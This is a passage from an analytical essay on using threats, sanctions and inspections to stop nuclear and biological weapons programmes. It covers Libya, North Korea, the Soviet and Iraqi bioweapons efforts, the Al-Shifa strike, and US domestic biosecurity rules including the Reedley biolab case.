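Other things changed in the same decade. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and countries that exported nuclear technology began to coordinate their export controls a few years later. Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was already in force. He also argues that export controls would have affected every country, so they can't explain why new programmes stopped only among states aligned with the United States.

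The threat was also less consistent than the law suggested. Jayita Sarkar, a historian, points out in her review for Saunders and colleagues that the United States largely overlooked Pakistan's programme in the 1980s because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. A government that knew the United States needed its help could reasonably doubt that sanctions would follow.

Macdonald's criticism matters most for credibility. She says that Miller mostly infers from what governments did whether they believed the threat, and Miller agrees that he would have liked more evidence from inside those governments. Lanoszka adds that the United States pressured South Korea and Taiwan quietly, so it is unclear how many other governments learned from their experience. Miller's comparison is good evidence that dependence and restraint went together after 1976, but weaker evidence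 that fear of sanctions was the reason.

### Libya

Libya is a harder case for this theory because it depended very little on the United States. The United States banned almost all trade with it in 1986, and the United Nations added sanctions in 1992, after Libya refused to hand over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, handed them over in 1999, and the United Nations suspended its sanctions. That year his envoys also offered to discuss giving up Libya's chemical weapons, but American officials wanted to settle the Lockerbie case first.

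At the same time, Gaddafi was buying a nuclear programme from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. Khan had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. He later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through middlemen and workshops in several countries. In 1997 Libya received 20 complete centrifuges and parts for 200 more. It later ordered 10,000 of a better model, and Khan's network sold it drawings for a bomb.

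In March 2003, as the United States and Britain prepared to invade Iraq, Libyan envoys told British intelligence that Gaddafi was ready to discuss his weapons. The secret talks went on for months, but Libya put off letting foreign experts in. Meanwhile American and British intelligence had penetrated Khan's network. In early October they arranged for the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, to divert to the Italian port of Taranto. Officials there removed five containers of centrifuge parts made in Malaysia. American and British experts were in Libya about two weeks later.

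On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The following month the United States flew the most sensitive documents and equipment to Tennessee. In February Khan confessed on Pakistani television to selling nuclear technology, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him.

American officials disagreed about why Gaddafi gave in. Vice-President Dick Cheney credited the Iraq war, noting that the announcement came days after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein. Gaddafi had reportedly told Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi that he had seen what happened in Iraq and was afraid. Flynt Leverett, who had worked on Middle East policy at the White House, instead credited years of talks and a clear offer to lift sanctions.

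The invasion of Iraq is a more likely explanation for the decision than Saddam's capture, which came too late to explain it. By then Libya had been negotiating for nine months and had already let the experts in. Libya had shown interest in a deal in 1999, but it offered only its chemical weapons and then kept buying centrifuges. The wish to escape sanctions explains why Gaddafi wanted to talk, but not why he gave up so much more in 2003.

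The seizure of the ship probably affected how much Gaddafi admitted. Until then he could hope to hand over some weapons and keep the centrifuges secret. He learned from the seized containers that the United States and Britain already knew about the centrifuges. Pauly recommends a similar kind of disclosure to make confession less risky. The seizure also suggested that Khan could no longer deliver in secret. Libya had never enriched uranium in any useful quantity, so without Khan its programme was worth little.

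### What Gaddafi's fall did to the promise

The United States lifted most of its sanctions on Libya in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In February 2011, Libyans rose up against Gaddafi. The United States and its allies began bombing his forces the next month, after he threatened the rebel city of Benghazi. NATO took over the campaign, and rebels killed him in October.

The 2011 intervention had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, and the assurances Gaddafi received in 2003 were informal. Libya might not have had a bomb by 2011 even if it had kept its programme, since it had made little progress in three decades. But a government considering a similar deal would look mainly at what happened to Gaddafi after he disarmed. North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament a trick to make the country easier to invade, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked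 Gaddafi for handing over his equipment.

In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller treats Libya as part of a pattern. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after 1991, but the sanctions stayed in place and the United States invaded in 2003. His latest example is the American exit from the 2015 deal with Iran. Miller concludes that the main weakness of American sanctions used to be doubt that the United States would impose them, and is now doubt that it will lift them. He suggests providing sanctions relief faster, reaching agreement with Congress earlier, and putting the nuclear issue ahead of other disputes. Israel and the United States have since attacked Iran during talks, which makes the problem he described worse.

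In *Preventive War and Its Alternatives*, Reiter (2006) recommended offering North Korea and similar states a pledge not to invade in exchange for major concessions. Such a pledge would have been easier to believe before 2011, when NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, who had agreed in 2003 to give up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programs.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. Inspectors soon found that it had probably made more plutonium than it admitted, and in 1993 it refused to let them look further. In spring 1994 it unloaded its Yongbyon reactor's spent fuel, which held enough plutonium for about five bombs.

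The Pentagon drew up a plan to bomb Yongbyon. According to Reiter, planners worried that North Korea had hidden some facilities and buried others too deep for the best American bombs. They also feared retaliation. Seoul, with about ten million people, is within range of North Korean artillery dug into the hills along the border. A defector who had attended high-level North Korean military meetings put the chance that a limited strike would lead to general war at about 80%. According to a 1995 estimate, such a war could kill up to 100,000 Americans and cost $100 billion, and Korean losses would have been far greater.

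Süvari (2023), in *Using Preventive Strike as A Nuclear Non-Proliferation Strategy*, compares the United States' decision not to attack North Korea with Israel's attack on Syria's reactor in 2007. He argues that an attacker needs good intelligence, the ability to hit the target, and forces that can deter or withstand retaliation. Israel met these conditions in Syria, but in Korea the United States could not be sure it knew every site and could not protect Seoul.

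The American threat was probably real in June 1994. President Bill Clinton was considering sending reinforcements and seeking sanctions when former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and returned with a North Korean offer to freeze its nuclear programme. In October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea stopped producing plutonium and let inspectors monitor Yongbyon. In return the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year, two power reactors less suited to making weapons, and better relations.

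The freeze lasted eight years. The United States was slow to ease sanctions and deliver the promised benefits, and North Korea secretly began work on enrichment. American officials confronted it about this in 2002, and that November the United States and its allies suspended the oil shipments. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and restarted its reactor. In September 2005, in talks with five other countries, it promised to abandon its weapons. But that same month the United States Treasury accused a bank in Macau of laundering money for North Korea, and Macau's authorities froze about $25 million in its North Korean accounts. North Korea tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006.

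Reiter notes an argument that the Agreed Framework was worthwhile even though North Korea cheated, because without it the country might have had about 100 nuclear weapons by 2002 instead of one or two. That estimate assumes North Korea would have finished and run its larger reactors, but inspectors could at least confirm that Yongbyon was idle while the freeze lasted.

### Which terms differed

The table compares the cases using the terms of the owner's choice.

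| Case | Loss for continuing (L) | Chance the enforcer would act (r) | Chance of detection (d) | Fear of punishment after stopping (*a*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1974–76 | high: loans, fuel and possibly protection | high, since refusing a loan was cheap | high | low while American troops stayed |
| Taiwan, 1988 | high: fuel and weapons | high | close to certain after Chang defected | moderate |
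| Libya, 2003 | continued sanctions, perhaps invasion | higher after the invasion of Iraq | high once the ship was seized | low enough to accept a deal |
| North Korea, 1994 | very high if war came | doubtful, because war would endanger Seoul | high at Yongbyon | lowered by the offer of oil and reactors |
| North Korea, 2002–06 | limited, since it had little trade with the United States | low for an attack, high for sanctions | low for enrichment | high after the invasion of Iraq and the dispute over the Agreed Framework |

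These ratings are judgements, and those for *a* are the least certain because they depend on what leaders privately believed. North Korea's distrust cannot have come from Gaddafi's fall, because its first nuclear test was five years earlier. The value of the bomb (B) also differed, since Libya had no realistic prospect of getting one soon, while North Korea already had plutonium and had lost the Soviet Union as a protector.

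North Korea depended heavily on trade with China, which had more economic leverage over it than any other country. China supplied most of its imported oil and could have hurt it far more through sanctions than the United States could. But China feared that North Korea's collapse would send refugees across the border and bring American troops closer, so it was unwilling to use its leverage fully.

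## Can force stop a state's biological weapons research?

Biological weapons programmes, which turn microbes or natural poisons into weapons, give outsiders much less to count or withhold than nuclear programmes do. When the United States pressed other countries to give up nuclear weapons, it could usually count reactors and centrifuges, or withhold fuel and loans. The Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons programme for almost two decades after promising not to have one, and nobody threatened to attack it. Iraq faced sanctions, inspectors and bombing over a much smaller programme. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003, about seven years after Iraq had given that programme up.

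### Why biology is harder to police than uranium

Destroying a stockpile of bacteria achieves little if someone keeps a vial, because a culture that doubles every hour grows about a million-fold in 20 hours with enough food. By contrast, a government that loses 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium has to enrich more, which takes a large plant. UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005) summarizes what United Nations inspectors learned in Iraq. They thought it virtually impossible to account for everything grown from a vial once scientists had opened it.

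The equipment used to make biological weapons is ordinary too. In 1990 Iraq took over a plant at Al Dawrah that a foreign company had built to make cattle vaccine. Iraq put up a few brick walls and produced botulinum toxin there. It made another poison at Al Fudaliyah, an agricultural research centre, without significantly changing the site. Inspectors visited the vaccine plant from 1991 to 1995 and concluded that it was legitimate.

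A biological programme also depends less on buildings than a nuclear one. *Biological Warfare*, a volume of the Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report, argues that a handful of good scientists with simple equipment can do most of the early work. If an air strike destroys their laboratory, they can set up another.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It prohibits types and quantities of biological agents that have no peaceful justification, rather than listing forbidden microbes, so a violation depends partly on what the work is for. The treaty has no inspectors to check this. A government that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto.

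Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. On 7 December 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

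In the first section's model of the owner's choice, these difficulties lower the chance of detection, d, and the chance that an attack ends the programme, s. With the numbers used for Iran, an owner who trusts the enforcer's promise of restraint stops if d is above about 45%. If scientists can regrow whatever the bombs destroy, s falls to zero and that owner stops only if d exceeds 67%.

### The Soviet programme

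The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its own weapons programme at about the same time. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines, which gave weapons scientists a cover for building laboratories and buying equipment. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, estimated that the whole programme, including the military's own laboratories, employed about 60,000 people at its peak. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases.

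In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980 but had no right to inspect the plant, and some American scientists found the meat story plausible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, led a team to the city in 1992 that mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and animals had died in villages farther along the same line.

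Reiter notes that American intelligence agencies were still debating in the 1980s whether the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. Much of the doubt ended in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. British and American leaders privately raised his account with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In January 1991 Western experts visited four Biopreparat sites, but their hosts evaded questions and kept them out of some rooms. Alibek helped organise that deception, and described it to the Americans after he left in 1992.

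Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and he ordered an end to the weapons work. That September Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's sites, beginning with non-military ones. Western experts visited several Biopreparat institutes, and Russian experts visited American and British sites. The arrangement lapsed in the mid-1990s before any outsiders had entered Russia's main military laboratories. The American government says Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

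No government ever threatened force. Weak evidence could explain this before 1989, but Pasechnik's defection made Western governments far more confident (a higher q in the enforcer's condition from the first section, q·s·V > C), and they still considered nothing stronger than private complaints. The most likely reason is that acting was too dangerous (a high C), since the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads. Western leaders also wanted Gorbachev's help with arms reductions and German unification, so they had reasons to avoid even a public quarrel.

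The clearest case of dismantling took place outside Russia, in Kazakhstan. The country inherited a huge anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk when the Soviet Union broke up, and it let the United States pay to take the plant apart.

### Inspectors in Iraq

The Security Council adopted Resolution 687 on 3 April 1991, after American-led forces had driven Iraq out of Kuwait. The resolution required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to let international inspectors supervise their destruction. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) for this work and gave the equivalent work on Iraq's nuclear programme to the IAEA. Sanctions on Iraq's oil exports were to last until it complied, and American and allied aircraft remained nearby.

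Inspectors made the fastest progress on the nuclear programme. In June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying away Iraq's electromagnetic separators while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. In September a team found bomb design documents in a Baghdad building, and Iraqi soldiers held the team in a car park for four days. The IAEA then had the main weapons sites demolished, and by early 1994 it had shipped all of Iraq's highly enriched reactor fuel out of the country.

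Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons, but by January 1991 it had filled more than 180 bombs and missile warheads with anthrax spores and toxins. It had built its main factory, Al Hakam, in the desert west of Baghdad in 1988 without foreign contractors, who might have revealed it. Allied planners didn't know about Al Hakam, so they never bombed it. They did destroy an infant formula factory at Abu Ghraib that they mistook for a key weapons site.

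UNSCOM first inspected Iraq's Al Hakam plant in September 1991. According to UNMOVIC, the inspectors noticed air defences, bunker-like buildings and a weak commercial case for the animal feed and pesticide that Iraq said it would make there. But their samples tested negative, and they assumed that nobody would grow dangerous bacteria in a plant with so few safety features. Iraq later explained that it had accepted the risk. As late as 1994 an internal inspection report cleared the site, which infuriated UNSCOM's analysts, according to a former official cited by CBW Events.

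UNSCOM made its breakthrough by checking Iraq's purchases of growth media, the nutrient mixture that bacteria need. Laboratories buy it in bulk, and unlike bacteria, it does not reproduce. In late 1994 UNSCOM compared Iraq's imports with what legitimate users could have consumed. Iraq had bought nearly 40 tonnes, far more than its hospitals needed, and the documents it offered to explain the purchases turned out to be forged. According to *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, this came to light in March 1995, just as at least two members of the Security Council were starting to press for an end to the sanctions. It persuaded them that Iraq was hiding something large.

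On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological agents in bulk at its Al Hakam plant, but denied putting them into weapons. In August Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the programme, fled to Jordan. Iraq expected him to talk, so it admitted filling 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with the agents, and said it had secretly destroyed these weapons in 1991. Iraq demolished Al Hakam under UN supervision in 1996.

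No air strike or new ultimatum came just before these admissions. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam gave up the biological programme because the economy was at its lowest point and he badly wanted the sanctions lifted. UNMOVIC says only that inspections and sanctions together "may have been a deterrent". Export controls had also slowed the programme, because foreign governments refused to license the large fermenters Iraq wanted in 1988. Force mattered mainly at the beginning, because Iraq would hardly have let in such inspectors if it had not just lost a war.

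### Desert Fox

After the admissions of 1995, UNSCOM trusted Iraq less. Its inspectors began to search for hidden documents and the people who had hidden them, often members of the units that guarded Saddam. Iraq burned papers, blocked access to buildings and threatened to shoot down the inspectors' surveillance aircraft. Iraq had some reason to worry about its security. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services.

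Threats of force gained the inspectors access to some sites. In February 1998, as American forces gathered in the Gulf, Iraq agreed to let inspectors visit presidential palaces, but it stopped cooperating again that autumn. In November President Clinton ordered an attack, then called it off at the last minute when Iraq backed down. A month later UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that the obstruction had continued. The United States and Britain then bombed Iraq for four days from 16 December in Operation Desert Fox, hitting nearly 100 targets, including the headquarters of the security services. The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years.

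According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam came to regard Desert Fox as the worst he could expect from Western military pressure. Carrying out a threat can therefore weaken the next one. In the first section's example of a strong threat, r is 0.9, L is 150 and the left side is 158.4, so the owner stops. If an attack convinces the owner that the enforcer will always act (r = 1), but that its attacks do less harm than expected (L = 40), the left side falls to 88 and the owner continues.

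Saddam also had little reason to expect a reward for complying. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that sanctions should be lifted once Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 Congress made it American policy to support Saddam's removal.

### When the programmes ended

After interviewing captured officials, the Iraq Survey Group dated the end of the programmes much earlier than the American government had.

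| Programme | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|
| Nuclear | ended in 1991; the ability to restart it decayed steadily afterwards |
| Chemical | stocks destroyed in 1991; no credible sign of later production |
| Biological | weapons destroyed in 1991 and 1992; programme abandoned in 1995–96 |
| Long-range missiles | old missiles gone after 1991; new designs beyond the permitted 150 km under way by 2002 |

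*Regime Strategic Intent*, the volume of the group's report that covers Saddam's aims, nevertheless concludes that he meant to rebuild these weapons once the sanctions ended. He told officials to keep the scientists employed. The group thought Iraq could have restarted basic biological production within weeks or months, but found no sign that it had tried. It did find several secret intelligence service laboratories that UN inspectors had never known about. The service's scientists had tested poisons on prisoners until the mid-1990s, apparently for use in assassinations.

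Inspections and sanctions ended Iraq's biological weapons programme but not its ability to revive it. Iraq does not seem to have made biological weapons while the inspectors were absent from 1998 to 2002. Saddam may still have feared discovery, or he may have decided that reviving the programme was not worth the risk of prolonging sanctions.

### Why Iraq could not prove it

Iraq had destroyed its weapons in secret and kept few records, so that it would never have to admit how many it had owned. UNSCOM (1998) called this its biggest problem in verifying Iraq's statements. Iraq once gave a false date for the destruction of some missile launchers and coached witnesses to support it for six years, until August 1997. It changed the date only after UNSCOM checked aerial photographs of the sites, which showed no activity at that time. By March 2003 inspectors had dug up remains of 128 of the 157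 biological bombs. The other 29 could have been destroyed too, or kept in working order in a bunker, although any agent in them would have decayed by then.

In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes Iraq's choice between revealing more, which made it look guilty, and denying more, when either would keep the sanctions in place. According to the Belfer Center's summary of a talk by Braut-Hegghammer, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*, Saddam's officials made this harder by acting as though they had something to hide, even after he ordered full cooperation in August 1995.

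Iran was another reason for secrecy. Saddam told the FBI agent who questioned him in 2004 that he had feared American punishment for keeping the inspectors out less than he feared Iran learning how weak Iraq was. He said the inspectors would have shown the Iranians where to do the most damage, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saddam's Weapons Bluff Aimed at Iran*. Saddam wanted the United States, but not Iran, to believe that Iraq had no banned weapons, and a UN finding to that effect would have reached both.

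Saddam Hussein gave this account as a prisoner explaining a disastrous mistake, so it may be too neat. His government also repeatedly said in public that it had no such weapons, which would have weakened any bluff. Fear for his own safety explains the obstruction of inspections around his palaces and guards at least as well. But other senior officials also told the Iraq Survey Group that they considered Iran the main enemy.

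By late 2002 American and British forces were preparing to invade, and Iraq let inspectors return. The threat was clearly credible, but cooperation no longer helped Iraq much. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell played the UN an intercepted order to remove any mention of "nerve agents" and presented it as evidence of concealment. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* recounts that a later Pentagon study concluded the order was part of an effort to clear out leftovers and comply.

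In 2006, the CIA reviewed its own mistakes about Iraq in a document that the National Security Archive (2012) obtained. The reviewers faulted analysts for not considering how events looked from inside a paranoid dictatorship. They also found that Iraq's statements had been mostly accurate by the end of 1995 (quoted in PJ Media, 2012). Analysts did not spend enough time considering whether Iraq had stopped lying, because it had lied for so long.

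### The factory in Khartoum

The American attack on Sudan in August 1998 concerned chemical weapons, but an attack on biological weapons research would need the same kind of evidence. On 7 August al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania and killed more than 200 people. On 20 August cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum and killed a watchman.

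The main physical evidence was a soil sample that a CIA agent had taken near the factory the previous December. A laboratory reported that the sample contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. American officials also linked the factory to Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, and to Iraqi weapons scientists. The factory supplied a large part of Sudan's medicines, although the officials at first said it made none.

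Reiter calls the evidence "quite weak". Critics pointed out that the case depended on one sample, and some chemists thought the laboratory could have mistaken a pesticide residue for EMPTA. The factory's owner, Salah Idris, had bought it several months after the agent took the soil. An American chemist he hired found no trace of EMPTA in samples from the ruins, although those were taken many months later, after a fire. Sudan asked the UN to investigate, but the United States opposed an investigation. The United States froze Idris's money but released it in 1999 after he sued. Senior officials continued to defend the strike, but the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks found in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

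One positive test is a poor reason to bomb a factory. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 of 100 suspect factories make weapons, and that a test catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the innocent ones. On average, it will flag 4.5 weapons factories and 4.75 innocent ones, so if every flagged factory were bombed, more than half of the attacks would hit innocent ones. Requiring a second, independent positive test cuts that share to about 6%, but the second test helps much less if the same pesticide would cause a false positive at both laboratories. UNMOVIC recommended using more than one laboratory after encountering both false positives and false negatives.

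### The mobile laboratories

Powell also told the UN that Iraq had biological weapons factories mounted on trucks. Most of the detail came from Rafid al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany in 1999. German officials would not let the CIA question him before the war, and some of them doubted his story. American military intelligence had already labelled one of the three other sources Powell cited a fabricator.

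Al-Janabi's story of mobile factories was plausible and hard to disprove because biological production can be small. Failing to find a truck is very weak evidence that none exists, unlike failing to find a reactor. American forces captured two suspicious trailers in spring 2003, and the CIA announced that they were the mobile factories. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the trailers had almost certainly been built only to produce hydrogen, and it found no trace of a truck programme elsewhere. In 2011 al-Janabi admitted that he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam.

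Scholars still disagree about how much the weapons mattered to the decision to invade. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into a security school, which thinks the Bush administration invaded mainly because it feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which thinks it invaded mainly to preserve and extend American power. If the second school is right, better intelligence might not have prevented the war, and Iraq could have done little short of changing its government to satisfy the United States.

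### What false alarms cost

Military action first harms people at or near the target. In Sudan, they included patients who relied on Al-Shifa's medicines. Werner Daum, Germany's ambassador at the time, later guessed that the loss had caused tens of thousands of deaths, but nobody has counted them, and other suppliers may have filled much of the gap. The war in Iraq killed about 4,500 American soldiers and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. Most of those civilians died in the violence that followed the invasion, and a state planning a short war may leave such deaths out of its estimate of the harm.

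Governments that watched also have less reason to believe the next accusation. Suppose an ally trusts an accuser as much as if eight of its last ten accusations had been true. After two false alarms, the record becomes eight out of twelve, and the ally's confidence drops from 80% to 67%. The enforcer in the first section needed to be about 71% confident before it would act, so an ally with the same threshold would now refuse to help, even if the new accusation was correct.

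In August 2013, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Prime Minister David Cameron asked the British parliament to support military action against Syria and conceded that Iraq had poisoned public opinion. Parliament voted against him. UN inspectors soon confirmed that sarin had been used. The United States was still threatening to strike, and in September Syria agreed to hand over its chemical weapons. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes but kept some, and used sarin again in 2017.

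## How do police and regulators stop dangerous biology at home?

The owner of an illegal laboratory should expect the police to raid it if they learn about it. But biological work is easy to hide, so the owner can reasonably hope that nobody will find out.

### The chance of being caught

Criminologists have long held that the certainty of punishment deters crime better than its severity. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, narrows this to the certainty of being caught. Imprisonment also requires charges and a conviction, but almost all the good evidence of deterrence concerns arrest. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises an earlier review by Nagin, calls being caught a "vastly more powerful deterrent" than the punishment. Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. He adds that people's estimates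 of the risk often, but not always, affect their behaviour.

Much of the evidence on deterrence comes from policing. In randomised trials, crime fell on the street corners where police concentrated their patrols. When German occupiers arrested the Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply. The evidence that longer sentences reduce crime is weaker. In Florida the expected sentence jumps when an offender turns 18 and moves to the adult courts, but the economists David Lee and Justin McCrary found only a slight drop in offending at that age.

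In the first section's model, doubling the loss L deters nearly as much as doubling the chance of detection d, so this finding needs an explanation. One possibility is that people give little weight to the distant future. Suppose someone gives each year in prison 80% of the weight of the year before. A five-year sentence then deters them as much as 3.4 years would if every year counted fully, and a ten-year sentence as much as 4.5. Doubling the sentence therefore adds only a third to the deterrent, while doubling the chance of being caught doubles it.

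Almost all of this research is about theft, violence, drugs and drunk driving. No comparable study covers scientists who might break biosafety rules, and known offences are probably too few for one. A scientist can lose a job, grants and a visa because of an arrest alone, which suggests that longer prison sentences would deter scientists even less than they deter burglars. But someone planning mass murder may not care about a career. Patrols also work because people see them, and someone growing bacteria in a garage may have no idea how likely detection is.

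### Registering the most dangerous germs

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier, using the letterhead of a made-up laboratory. Owning plague bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress responded by regulating shipments of the most dangerous germs. After someone mailed anthrax in 2001, killing five people, Congress regulated possession too.

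The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers about 60 microbes and toxins, including anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. A laboratory that wants to hold one must register, name an official responsible for compliance and list the people who will have access. The FBI checks those people against its databases, and the law excludes felons and fugitives, among others. Inspectors visit before approving the registration and then at least every three years. The laboratory must keep an inventory, get approval before sending an agent elsewhere and promptly report any theft, loss or release.

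Holding a listed agent without registering can bring five years in prison. Under a separate law, holding any biological agent of a type or quantity that has no peaceful justification can bring ten years, and holding one for use as a weapon can bring a life sentence.

The roughly 230 registered laboratories can expect regular visits. The Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 Annual Report Key Statistics* lists 196 inspections that year. Inspectors referred one laboratory to the Department of Agriculture's enforcement branch and none to the health department's inspector general. So few referrals could mean that laboratories mostly follow the rules or that inspectors prefer to have problems fixed quietly.

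Registration does little to stop a trusted insider. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked with anthrax legitimately. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and some scientists still doubt the case. Registration also does nothing about people who never register, or about germs not on the list. Howell (2026), in *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity*, describes the registration programme as the only federal biosafety law with enforceable legal penalties.

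### Control through funding

The government controls most other research on pathogens mainly through funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, attaches safety rules to its grants. A university that takes NIH money for genetic engineering must apply the rules to all its genetic engineering projects, including privately funded ones. A company that takes no federal money doesn't have to follow them.

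Losing federal funding can be a heavy punishment, but it can come slowly. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, passed part of an NIH grant to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In August 2021, EcoHealth filed a progress report almost two years late. The report described an experiment in which mice infected with an altered bat coronavirus became sicker than those infected with the original. The US government suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024 and barred it from federal money for five years in January 2025.

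President Trump tightened these conditions on 5 May 2025 with an executive order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). It concerns "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a germ more harmful or easier to spread and could have serious consequences for society. The order lists seven outcomes that count, such as making a germ resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. It told agencies to:

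- end federal funding for such research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight;
- suspend other federally funded work of this kind until a new policy was ready;
- add grant terms under which a violation can cost an institution its current funding and up to five years of eligibility for life-science grants.

The order Trump signed on 5 May 2025 gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy on risky pathogen research. That policy was due to take effect the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, and institutions had already prepared for it. The office also had 90 days to revise rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and 180 days to produce a strategy for research without federal funding and a request to Congress for any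 missing legal powers.

The suspension took effect quickly. In summer 2025 the NIH had its grant holders review their own work, and it halted dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. But the science office missed its September deadline for the policy meant to replace the suspension, and Howell's March 2026 survey of the federal rules listed the 2024 policy and mentioned no replacement. A scientist could therefore lose a grant under a broad definition before learning what would be allowed later.

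She also found that most of the rules still covered only federally funded work, although about a quarter of American pathogen research takes place in the private sector. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab* reported, citing the Government Accountability Office, that nobody in the federal government oversees privately funded research on pathogens outside the select agent list, even work that could make a germ capable of causing a pandemic. Buyers of those pathogens did not have to show identification, although buyers of some cold medicines do.

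### A garden hose in Reedley

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in the small Californian city of Reedley, saw a garden hose sticking out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found people in lab coats, about 1,000 mice and freezers full of vials, some labelled with the names of diseases. The operator was Jia Bei Zhu, a Chinese citizen using a false name. He was wanted in Canada, where a court had ordered him to pay C$330 million for stealing intellectual property.

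An earlier inspection had found much of this. According to *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California, a customer sued Zhu's company in mid-2022 and got a court order to inspect its earlier premises in Fresno. The inspection found animals in an unsealed room, and pathogens and toxins stored in juice and soda containers. Zhu moved the business to Reedley and changed its name.

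Harper told the county and the FBI. The House committee reports that about two months later, the FBI told her it had closed its investigation because it believed the property held no weapons of mass destruction. City officials searched the building on 16 March 2023 under a local inspection warrant. They then spent weeks asking the CDC for help, which came in May after their member of Congress, Jim Costa, intervened. Federal agents arrested Zhu in October, ten months after Harper's first visit.

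The legal powers that worked were mostly local and had little to do with biosafety. Reedley relied on its building code and on court orders to remove a public nuisance. The city paid for the $350,000 clean-up through a decades-old ordinance that let it make a claim against the property, according to an article on the website of Rep. Jim Costa's office. The city and county also had to defend a $30 million lawsuit over the materials they destroyed, until a court dismissed it.

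It is still unclear how dangerous the laboratory was. CDC staff listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, but they relied on the labels and tested nothing, even though the city offered to pay. They found no evidence of select agents. Workers clearing the building later reported a freezer labelled "Ebola", but nobody had a photograph of the label, and the city had destroyed the contents by the time the CDC replied to its email. The committee called the CDC's response unacceptable, and the agency said it "strongly disputes" the criticism, Newsweek reported.

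Federal prosecutors say that the FBI, the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) determined that the pathogens were left over from a failed attempt to make Covid tests and posed no risk to humans. This explanation is plausible because a test maker needs samples to check its tests against. Even the committee thought that the labelled pathogens, apart from Ebola, did not fit a weapons programme. But nobody can now check what was in the unlabelled and coded vials.

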